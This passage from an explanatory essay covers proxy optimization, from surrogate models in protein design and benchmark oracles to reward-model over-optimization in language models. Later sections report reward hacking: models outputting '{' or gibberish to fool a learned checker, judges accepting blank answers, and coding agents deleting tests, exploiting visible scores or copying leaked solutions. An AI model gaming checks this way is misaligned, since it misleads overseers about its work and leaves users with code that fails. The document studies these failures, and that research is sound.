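Qian and colleagues show that a surrogate doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, provided it is accurate at the points the search visits. For gradient descent on a convex function, they prove that after T steps the shortfall is at most

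(L + ζ)W/√T + ζW,

where L is the steepest possible slope, W is the width of the search space and ζ is the largest error in the surrogate's slope along the path. More steps shrink the first term, leaving an error of at most ζW. This is reassuring if ζ is small, but an engineer can't measure it from a fixed dataset, and the surrogate's own errors help decide which points the search visits. On the farmer's path, the error in the slope grows from 0.1 at 2 sacks to 1.9 at 20.

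Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem motivates their practical method but doesn't prove that it works. The method links designs from the dataset into sequences in which each design is close to the previous one and the scores improve. It chooses the next design in a sequence using the slopes of several surrogates, allowing for their uncertainty. It then uses the full sequences to train a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise. The engineer requests sequences that end with a high score, clusters the resulting designs and selects a varied batch.

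An earlier method, BONET, sorts designs by score to form its sequences, so consecutive designs can have little in common. Another method, GTG, links only neighbouring designs but chooses among them at random. Qian and colleagues' method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five *Design-Bench* tasks. BONET, GTG and a third method also did better in almost all cases when they used its sequences. This is decent evidence that local, directed sequences help, but the inventors ran the tests themselves, and an average rank doesn't show how large the improvements were. The method still relies on surrogates to decide which direction is better, so it can inherit errors they share.

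### Benchmarks that use another learned model as the judge

A benchmark needs an *oracle*, a way to determine the true value of any design a method proposes. For TF Bind 8, the oracle is a table of laboratory measurements covering every possible sequence, and for the robots it is a physics simulator. For superconductors, and for a molecule task based on the ChEMBL drug database, Trabucco and colleagues used random forests trained on the full dataset. They accepted that these oracles make the benchmark less realistic, because the alternative was a laboratory experiment for every proposed design.

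Learned oracles are common in scientific design. Kim and colleagues list 20 benchmark tasks in biology, chemistry and materials science, 12 of which rely on a learned model. The others use formulas, simulators or tables of measurements. Kim and colleagues warn that inaccurate oracles make evaluations less convincing.

The oracles in *Design-Bench* vary in accuracy even on held-out examples from their own datasets. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values is about 0.92 for superconductors but only 0.71 for the ChEMBL task. *Design-Bench* uses that ChEMBL measurement because it was unusually easy to predict; for most others, the correlation was below 0.5. The oracles may be much less accurate on the unusual designs that an optimizer proposes.

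A random forest also can't predict a value above the highest in its training data, because it only averages those values. If a method found a much better superconductor, the benchmark would underrate it. The benchmark could also overrate a protein that cells can't produce. If no dataset contains such proteins, the surrogate and the oracle could both give it a high score, and the benchmark would report a success. Plain gradient ascent has the highest superconductor score in the table above, but that score is hard to interpret with this oracle.

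*Overconfident Oracles* (2025) compared 12 methods for designing biological sequences, scoring them with oracles that had different architectures and random starting points. The resulting rankings conflicted, so one method could look better than another because of an arbitrary choice in training the oracle. The paper points to the oracles' poor performance on sequences unlike their training data, and it proposes additional checks of whether a sequence is biologically feasible.

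A benchmark can also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. Trabucco and colleagues considered a task to design brighter fluorescent proteins but left it out of their final benchmark, since eight of their ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865. On the ChEMBL task, their published raw scores put model inversion networks well above Bayesian optimization, but the normalized scores put them well below it. Normalization rescales scores without changing their order, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

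Even with an exact oracle, the best score in a batch can overstate how well a method works. The TF Bind 8 training set is the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences, so a random sequence has an even chance of beating the best training design, and a batch of 128 random sequences is practically certain to contain one that does. The median score of the proposed designs is more informative. The median for all sequences is about 0.44, compared with 0.61 for gradient ascent, 0.43 for CbAS and 0.42 for autofocused CbAS. By this measure, gradient ascent learned something useful about DNA that laboratory measurements confirm, but a typical CbAS design was no better than a random sequence.

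Rankings can also depend on how researchers set up a task. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CMA-ES was the worst method in the 95th-percentile setting but performed excellently in the 60th-percentile setting. The winner of a published comparison therefore may not suit an engineer's new problem.

### Test functions with exact answers

*Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing learned oracles with artificial problems, called *Ehrlich functions*, that have some of the structure of real ones. An Ehrlich function scores a sequence of letters using a fixed formula, so the scores contain no errors and take almost no time to compute.

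The formula rewards sequences that contain certain *motifs*, which are short patterns of letters with specified gaps between them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives it as

f(x) = g(h(x, motif 1)) × … × g(h(x, motif c))

for feasible sequences, and minus infinity for all others. Here h measures how much of a motif the sequence contains, and g can make the effect of one letter depend on which others are present. A sequence is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring letters. This represents proteins that cells can't produce, for which a laboratory would get no useful measurement.

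Suppose there are two motifs of four letters each and g leaves h unchanged. A sequence with all of the first motif and half of the second scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A sequence with all of the first and none of the second scores 0, so completing the first motif adds nothing to the score until part of the second appears. The function can also be coarser, for example by giving credit only for half a motif or a whole one. A single correct letter might then leave the score unchanged, which gives the search less guidance.

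Researchers know that Ehrlich functions have a perfect solution, and can make them harder to solve by using longer sequences, more motifs or coarser scores. Stanton and colleagues found that the functions can be difficult for a standard genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines good sequences. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) adds that Ehrlich functions avoid the choice between accuracy and speed that comes with simulating real molecules.

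A high score on an Ehrlich function can't come from an error in the scoring, which is an advantage over learned oracles. But it shows only that a method can handle feasibility rules and interacting motifs of this kind, and real proteins may have other constraints that the formula leaves out. Kim and colleagues consider Ehrlich functions a promising direction, but note that success on synthetic functions may not carry over to practical problems. Ehrlich functions are best for checking whether a search method works at all before anyone spends money on laboratory tests.

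### Is novelty predictable?

*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) asks how engineers can go beyond existing knowledge while controlling the risk of failure. Engineers who trust a model too much outside its data will probably produce useless designs, but those who never extrapolate can't find anything new. Generative models don't remove this dilemma. *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021) points out that most of them learn to imitate existing designs, which keeps their output realistic but discourages novelty.

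Whether a surrogate can find designs better than any in its data depends partly on what is new about them. Trabucco and colleagues explain that it can if a design's value is the sum of separate contributions from its parts. The dataset may contain the best version of each part in different designs, and the surrogate only has to combine them. Each part is then within the observed range, even though the full design is not.

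How much there is to learn about a sequence's value depends on what we assume about its structure. With four possible letters at each position, there are 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences. If each letter contributes separately to the value, 25 numbers determine the value of every sequence, one for a baseline sequence and three for the possible changes at each position. If pairs of letters also interact, there are 252 more numbers to learn. If nothing is known about the structure, every sequence needs its own measurement.

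These differences are much more serious for a large protein. The fluorescent protein in Trabucco and colleagues' dataset has 237 positions, with 20 possible amino acids at each. Describing the separate contribution of each amino acid at each position takes about 4,500 numbers, and the dataset's 56,086 measured variants could be enough to estimate them. Describing the interactions between pairs takes about 10 million more. A surrogate might predict the effect of one new change well and still fail when a search makes twenty changes at once, because most of those changes never appeared together in its training data.

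An engineer who can test a batch of final designs can take some risks. If each of 128 bold designs has an independent 2% chance of being a breakthrough, the chance of at least one is about 92%. But designs from the same surrogate don't fail independently, and all 128 could fail together if they rely on the same false prediction. The engineer therefore has good reason to include designs from models that make different assumptions, and some designs that stay close to her data.

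## Reward models under reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection

Developers of language models face much the same problem as the protein engineer. They want good answers, but paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much. They therefore train a *reward model* on a limited number of human judgements and optimize its score instead.

### Learning a score from comparisons

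People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give consistent marks, so reward models usually learn from pairs. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores M(A) and M(B), its predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(M(A) − M(B)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

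The developer can then optimize the score by best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games by having people watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. It is unclear how anyone would write a formula for a good backflip, but one robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour.

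### Frozen reward models

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of recent clips and updating the reward model. When they instead used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Early in training, an agent probably loses most points, so the first clips would have contained few examples of winning one.

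In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward model from a successful run in each of nine games and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, but it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score fell sharply, because it had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

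The frozen model had learned from the first agent's behaviour, but the second agent could behave differently. If the reward model is still learning, annotators can mark such behaviour as bad once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures only with frozen models, though scores sometimes dipped temporarily with updated models, especially when the labels contained errors.

### A gold model in place of people

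Language models have no true score like the one researchers can hide from an agent in an Atari game. Measuring quality precisely at many stages of optimization would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

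They measured the amount of optimization by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. If the gold score starts at zero, it follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at zero about 2.7 times further out. (The second formula can't be right very close to zero, where it has an infinite slope.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

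The formulas describe averages over many questions, and results for a single question are much more erratic. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 draws, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 draws it picked a sentence about tornadoes that scored −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes that scored 0.55.

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes while β fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

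A larger language model gained less from optimization because its answers started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's. Both the rise and the fall in gold score took far more KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Some newer methods adjust the language model directly to fit the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods have the same problem, and that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results when GPT-4 is the judge.

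### Selection on noise and extremal failure

Gao and colleagues used their formulas to separate two kinds of loss. Well-behaved noise alone would slow the rise of the gold score but not reverse it. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart, or ordinary selection on noise. They attribute the β term, which makes the gold score curve turn down, mostly to extremal Goodhart.

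Suppose that for best-of-n the proxy score is 1.4d, α is 1 and β is 0.2:

| Draws | Proxy score | Loss from noise (0.4d) | Loss from the β term (0.2d²) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.40 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 4.43 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 6.22 | 1.78 | 3.94 | 0.50 |

At first, noise causes most of the shortfall, but the β term causes the entire decline after the peak at about 1,400 draws. Without that term, the gold score would equal d and keep rising.

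This separation is less clean than it appears in the table. The proxy score is only roughly linear in d, and a straight line did not fit the best-of-n results well. Causal Goodhart would look much like noise, while thick-tailed noise could bend the curve down and be counted in the β term.

The extremal interpretation is more convincing for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can make a language model produce answers that it would almost never have given before. In best-of-n, every candidate is an ordinary sample from the original model, much like the answers in the reward model's training pairs, and the selected answer is unusual only in its high score. This makes it hard to tell whether a badly overrated answer lies outside the observed range or is a rare large error within it.

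The formula for reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate how much fresh feedback helps. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. Retraining reduces the loss from the β term but leaves the loss from noise unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large enough k.

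### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

A proxy can learn its labels perfectly and still fail if the labels don't reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because their experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition. Most people would say "A sponge" is the right answer to the riddle, but the gold model scored the pothole sentence higher.

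The gold model is also a learned proxy for human judgement, so its scores could mislead in either direction. If it shares an error with the smaller models, such as scoring long answers too highly, optimization can make answers worse while the gold score rises. But optimized answers may also be unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so a falling gold score need not mean that people would like them less.

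The Atari experiments show how real people can differ from a synthetic judge. In most games, human feedback worked about as well as labels computed from the game score, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong it was clearly worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalized the character's death, which doesn't lower the game score. In some games, people tried to encourage promising exploration, but the resulting reward models trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

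### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues did not find a neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the average improvement is at most

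σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The improvement therefore can't exceed what we would expect from picking the best of the relevant ones. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The prediction was tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, the test measured the highest gold score reached at any level of optimization. The predicted √(ln M) curve fitted these scores with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a plain ln M curve fitted about equally well. Under either curve, each further improvement in the gold score requires many times more data.

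Their theory explains why the gold score would stop rising better than it explains why the score falls. In their model, an ideal proxy would give unfamiliar answers an average score, so further optimization would stop helping but do no harm. A real reward model extrapolates to unfamiliar answers and can overrate them. Their experiments also used the gold score to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

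### Accuracy on a test set

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting language model the "proxy gap". Several comparisons suggest that the gap is wide.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Their accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one test set had a correlation of 0.37 with performance after training, while a score that also took the reward model's reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95.

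Range restriction probably explains some of the weak correlation in *R-Align*, because all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy varied more, from 55.5% to 68.5% among eight strong reward models, but the language models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model produced the highest score. Accuracy was no help in choosing among these eight, although the scores varied too little to show that it is harmful.

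*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This is because reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, while best-of-n uses only their ranking. Poor results after training are therefore not always a Goodhart failure.

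### Errors among the top-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the best answers. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let G(u) be its rank by true quality. Their theorem assumes that reinforcement learning makes each answer more common in proportion to e^(λu), where λ is the strength of optimization. The average true rank afterwards is

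∫ G(u) × λe^(λu)/(e^λ − 1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. As λ grows, nearly all the weight falls on answers with u close to 1. KL depends on λ but not on the proxy's errors.

We can use the formula to compare two faulty reward models. One reverses the order of the best tenth of answers and ranks everything else correctly. The other ranks the best tenth correctly but reverses the order of the remaining nine tenths. The table gives the chance that an answer after training beats a random answer from the original model:

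| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | KL = 1.3 | KL = 2.4 | KL = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Best tenth reversed | 99% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Other nine tenths reversed | 19% | 64% | 93% | 99% |

These KL values correspond to taking the best of about 9, 29 and 100 answers. At the highest value, the reward model with 19% accuracy beats the one with 99%. The more accurate model wins when there is little optimization, so errors among the top-ranked answers decide the result only once optimization is fairly strong. Even then, the win rate never ends up below 90% if only the order of the best tenth is reversed. A serious collapse requires the proxy to rank poor answers at the top.

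The theorem also assumes that equally good answers always get the same proxy score. This rules out ordinary noise and a preference for long answers over equally good short ones.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual reward model with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them by finding what distinguished two answers. The answers came either from a good language model or from a better one, which they call "great". The first two columns of figures show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference, counting ties as errors. The last shows how often the trained model beat a stronger one on medical questions, again according to GPT-4.1:

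| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The second and third rows best support the claim. Compared with the good pair, the great pair made the rubric more accurate on stronger answers and less accurate on weaker ones, and training went better. But the last rubric gave the best result even though it was slightly less accurate on stronger answers than the one before it, so accuracy on those answers can't be all that matters.

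In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined once peaked early and then declined rapidly. Models trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer but eventually declined too.

### Tests against human judgement

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which makes it another synthetic gold standard. To partly address this, Zhang and colleagues also used medical and financial benchmarks with criteria curated by experts. Scores on these also peaked and then fell, so GPT-4.1's preferences alone don't explain the decline. However, the experts set the criteria in advance and did not compare the answers themselves.

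Few studies use human judges to measure over-optimization in language models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies relied on synthetic judges, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores throughout training. It used GPT-4o instead of people for its own "realistic" test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also used a synthetic judge, a gold reward model, to test best-of-n with up to 405 draws. Of the three proxies it compared, the standard one gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest.

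Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the reliability of a reward model's highest scores before deployment, but the check requires independent verification against the ground truth. In the Atari experiments, the game score provided that ground truth, and these experiments remain some of the clearest evidence that optimizing a frozen reward model can make an agent worse at its real task.

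## Whether learned proxies extrapolate worse than hand-written ones

The reward models that failed in Atari games and when compared with gold models were learned proxies. A *hand-written proxy* is an explicit rule, formula or program that people write, such as "pick the tallest man". To choose between the two kinds, a developer needs to know which is more accurate within the observed range, which errs more outside it, and whose errors are easier to predict.

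Suppose a rival scout trains a neural network to predict ability from video. The network can pick up balance and timing, which nobody could reduce to a formula, so among ordinary players it will probably predict ability better than height does. But its training data contain nobody like Robert Wadlow, and its prediction for him could be almost anything. A tape measure still gives his height correctly. The height rule fails because it ignores everything except height, and a scout who selects hard enough will find a man who lacks the rest. Still, anyone who reads the rule can predict that it will pick the tallest man available and can ask in advance what else is unusual about such men, whereas nobody can make that kind of prediction by reading a network's weights.

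### Two ways to check a mathematical answer

The most direct comparison is in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested hand-written rules against language models at checking whether a model's answer to a maths problem matches the known correct answer. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct after finding that these agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

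When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, it was right about 99% of the time or more. It erred by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "45°" when the reference answer was π/4. Across four collections of maths problems, the simplest of three checkers, which mainly compares strings of characters, rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The other two, which also parse mathematical notation, rejected 7% to 8%. On broader science questions, the three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. One of the better checkers also wrongly rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

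General-verifier, a model trained to check answers, rejected only 3% of correct maths answers, and about 99% of the answers it accepted were correct. But learned checkers varied a lot, and one small general-purpose model rejected 24% of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues then used the checkers as rewards for reinforcement learning. In their hybrid design, the rules judge each answer first, and a learned checker gives a second opinion only if the rules reject it. The table shows test scores after training, taking the best point of each maths run:

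| Reward | Maths, first collection | Maths, second collection | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the team's own fine-tuned checker | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

General-verifier beat the rules in all three settings, but the team's own checker led to reward hacking in each. On the first collection, the checker's rewards rose sharply after about 450 rounds of training, while the rewards GPT-4o would have given eventually fell steeply. The language model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

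Fine-tuning had made this checker more accurate on ordinary answers. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. But the version without fine-tuning caused no visible hacking and gave the best result on the first collection, 57.3. It still accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6% of direct tests, so it isn't safe. Huang and colleagues suspect that the language model they trained was too weak to exploit this.

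Under optimization, the direction of a checker's errors matters more than their number. A wrong rejection withholds reward and slows learning, but a search can find a wrongly accepted answer and repeat it. The fine-tuned checker accepted meaningless symbols such as "{" 29.5% of the time. At that rate, an honest attempt still gets more reward on average than "{" on a problem the language model can solve half the time, but "{" gets about three times as much on a problem the model can solve one time in ten. Cheating therefore becomes the better strategy first on the hardest problems. The hybrid design doesn't prevent this, because its rules reject "{" and then pass it to the learned checker.

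Some learned checkers are much harder to exploit. For example, xVerify-3B gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. It rejected about 5% of correct maths answers, fewer than any of the rule-based checkers, and each of six main types of attack fooled it at most about 1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a language model with xVerify-3B as the second judge, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This was a single run with a fairly small language model, but it is evidence against the idea that learned checkers always fail under optimization.

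### Blank answers that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with a similar accident. During one of their training runs, a language model's answers shrank to a few words such as "Solution", and the judge, another language model, kept rewarding them. They then tested judges on ten trivial answers, including a blank space, a colon and the phrase "Thought process:". The judges saw the correct answer each time. The last column shows their accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary answers:

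| Judge | Trivial answers accepted | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 95.7% |
| Judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 94.5% |

A rule-based checker scored only 67% on VerifyBench, so the judges were far more accurate within the usual range. But their accuracy there is almost no help in predicting how often they accept a blank answer.

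These errors are also hard to predict. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted blank answers to 57.7% of the questions in one maths collection but to none in a general one. Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and fairly few false acceptances, while those with 32 and 72 billion were easier to fool. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the two answers to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found the same model hard to fool, since their standard prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

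The retrained judge learned from 20,000 extra examples, each the opening sentence of an ordinary solution, labeled "wrong". None of the ten test answers was among them, so the repair generalized. However, the ten answers are fixed, and a new search against the retrained judge might find other wrong answers that it accepts, just as new searches found images that fooled classifiers trained to give low confidence to noise.

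DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for maths, coding and logic when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. Trained with rule-based rewards alone, an early version improved its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps.

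DeepSeek still needed learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek had trained that model on non-reasoning questions, so programming performance may have fallen because the reward didn't measure it, not because the model scored helpfulness wrongly. This weakens the run as evidence that learned proxies extrapolate worse. DeepSeek published no test comparing the two kinds of reward on the same reasoning problems.

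### Long carbon chains

Hand-written proxies have failures of their own, and chemistry has a well-known one. logP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water. Some oiliness helps a drug to be absorbed, but too much makes a molecule useless. Researchers who test molecule-design methods often maximize *penalized logP*, which *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) defines as

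logP − (difficulty of synthesis) − (penalty for large rings).

Nothing in this formula stops a molecule from growing. *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization for Biological Sequence Design with Denoising Autoencoders* (2022) points out that maximizing logP amounts to finding long hydrocarbon chains, and that the two penalties don't fix this. In a comparison from *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024), the method MolDQN scored 11.8 with a limit on molecule length, while MARS scored 45.0 without one. A limit mostly determines where the search stops, and the best molecules in *TRACE* (2026) averaged 59.8 atoms other than hydrogen, close to the maximum allowed. *TRACE* uses the score only as a diagnostic of an easily exploited objective.

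Long carbon chains are very oily, so the formula measures their oiliness correctly and fails because of what it leaves out. Other failures come from the software's estimate of logP, which is itself a model fitted to measurements. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) reports a rare molecule that scored very high because iodine adds more to logP per atom than any other element in that model. The predicted properties of such molecules are probably wrong. Optimizers have therefore exploited both the hand-written and the learned parts of penalized logP. A chemist could have predicted the carbon chains by reading the formula, but would have needed to inspect the fitted values to predict the iodine.

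### Passing the tests without doing the work

Programmers write unit tests to check that code behaves correctly on particular inputs. A coding agent can satisfy them by fixing the code, but also by deleting a failing test or writing code that works only for the tested inputs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this cheating by altering the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass the altered tests only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate shows how often it cheats.

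Agents often take shortcuts in related settings. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks with a visible score and found that they exploited the score in 403 of 1,326 runs (30%). Twelve of the agents did so at least once, and more capable agents tended to do so more often. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), agents tried to use leaked solutions in 58.7% to 91.0% of cases on one set of programming problems. Telling them to solve the problems independently reduced this to 9.4% to 14.2%.

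These rates describe different kinds of failure. Code copied from a leaked solution may work perfectly, in which case the tests measure the code's quality accurately but not the agent's ability. Code that works only for the tested inputs will also fail when the user runs it on others. The large effect of one instruction also suggests that many of the agents could do the work honestly and took the shortcut because they hadn't been told not to.

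### Sudden failures in capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how flawed hand-written rewards perform as agents become more capable. They wrote nine proxies for simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game, and trained agents on each proxy using neural networks of different sizes. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped abruptly at a particular network size.

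In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average journey and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a highway by slightly slowing the others. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never let it merge. To see why this pays, suppose that 20 cars on a 3 km highway drive at 30 metres per second, or at 25 if one more car joins them:

| | Average speed | Average journey |
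|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 25 m/s | 2 minutes |
| The car waits on the ramp for an hour | 28.6 m/s | over 4 minutes |

Increasing the average speed of traffic, the proxy, usually reduces the average journey time, which is the goal. This relationship can fail when a car never moves, because a stationary car can lower the average speed only a little but can increase the average journey time without limit.

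Training time was another measure of capability. For an Atari proxy that had seemed harmless as networks grew, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. But more capable agents didn't always do worse. In another version of the game, where the proxy rewarded survival and penalized shooting, larger networks survived longer and scored more points.

Pan and colleagues chose flawed proxies on purpose, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail. Their more useful result is how abruptly the failures appeared. Being able to read a proxy helps people foresee what may go wrong, but it helps much less with predicting when. A careful reader could have noticed that average speed ignores a stranded car, but tests on smaller neural networks gave little warning of when an agent would exploit this.

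### A written reward as evidence

People usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had considered.

In their example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to encounter only grass and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives through it. A reward that also penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

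To make this precise, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Let w be the true weights, and let φ be the average features that result when a robot follows the written reward in the environment Alice designed it for. The chance that she would write that reward is proportional to

exp(β w·φ),

where a higher β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of w after seeing the written reward:

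P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ)/Z(w).

Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written. Because her environment contains no lava, the lava count in φ is zero for each of them. The weight on lava therefore doesn't affect the fraction, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

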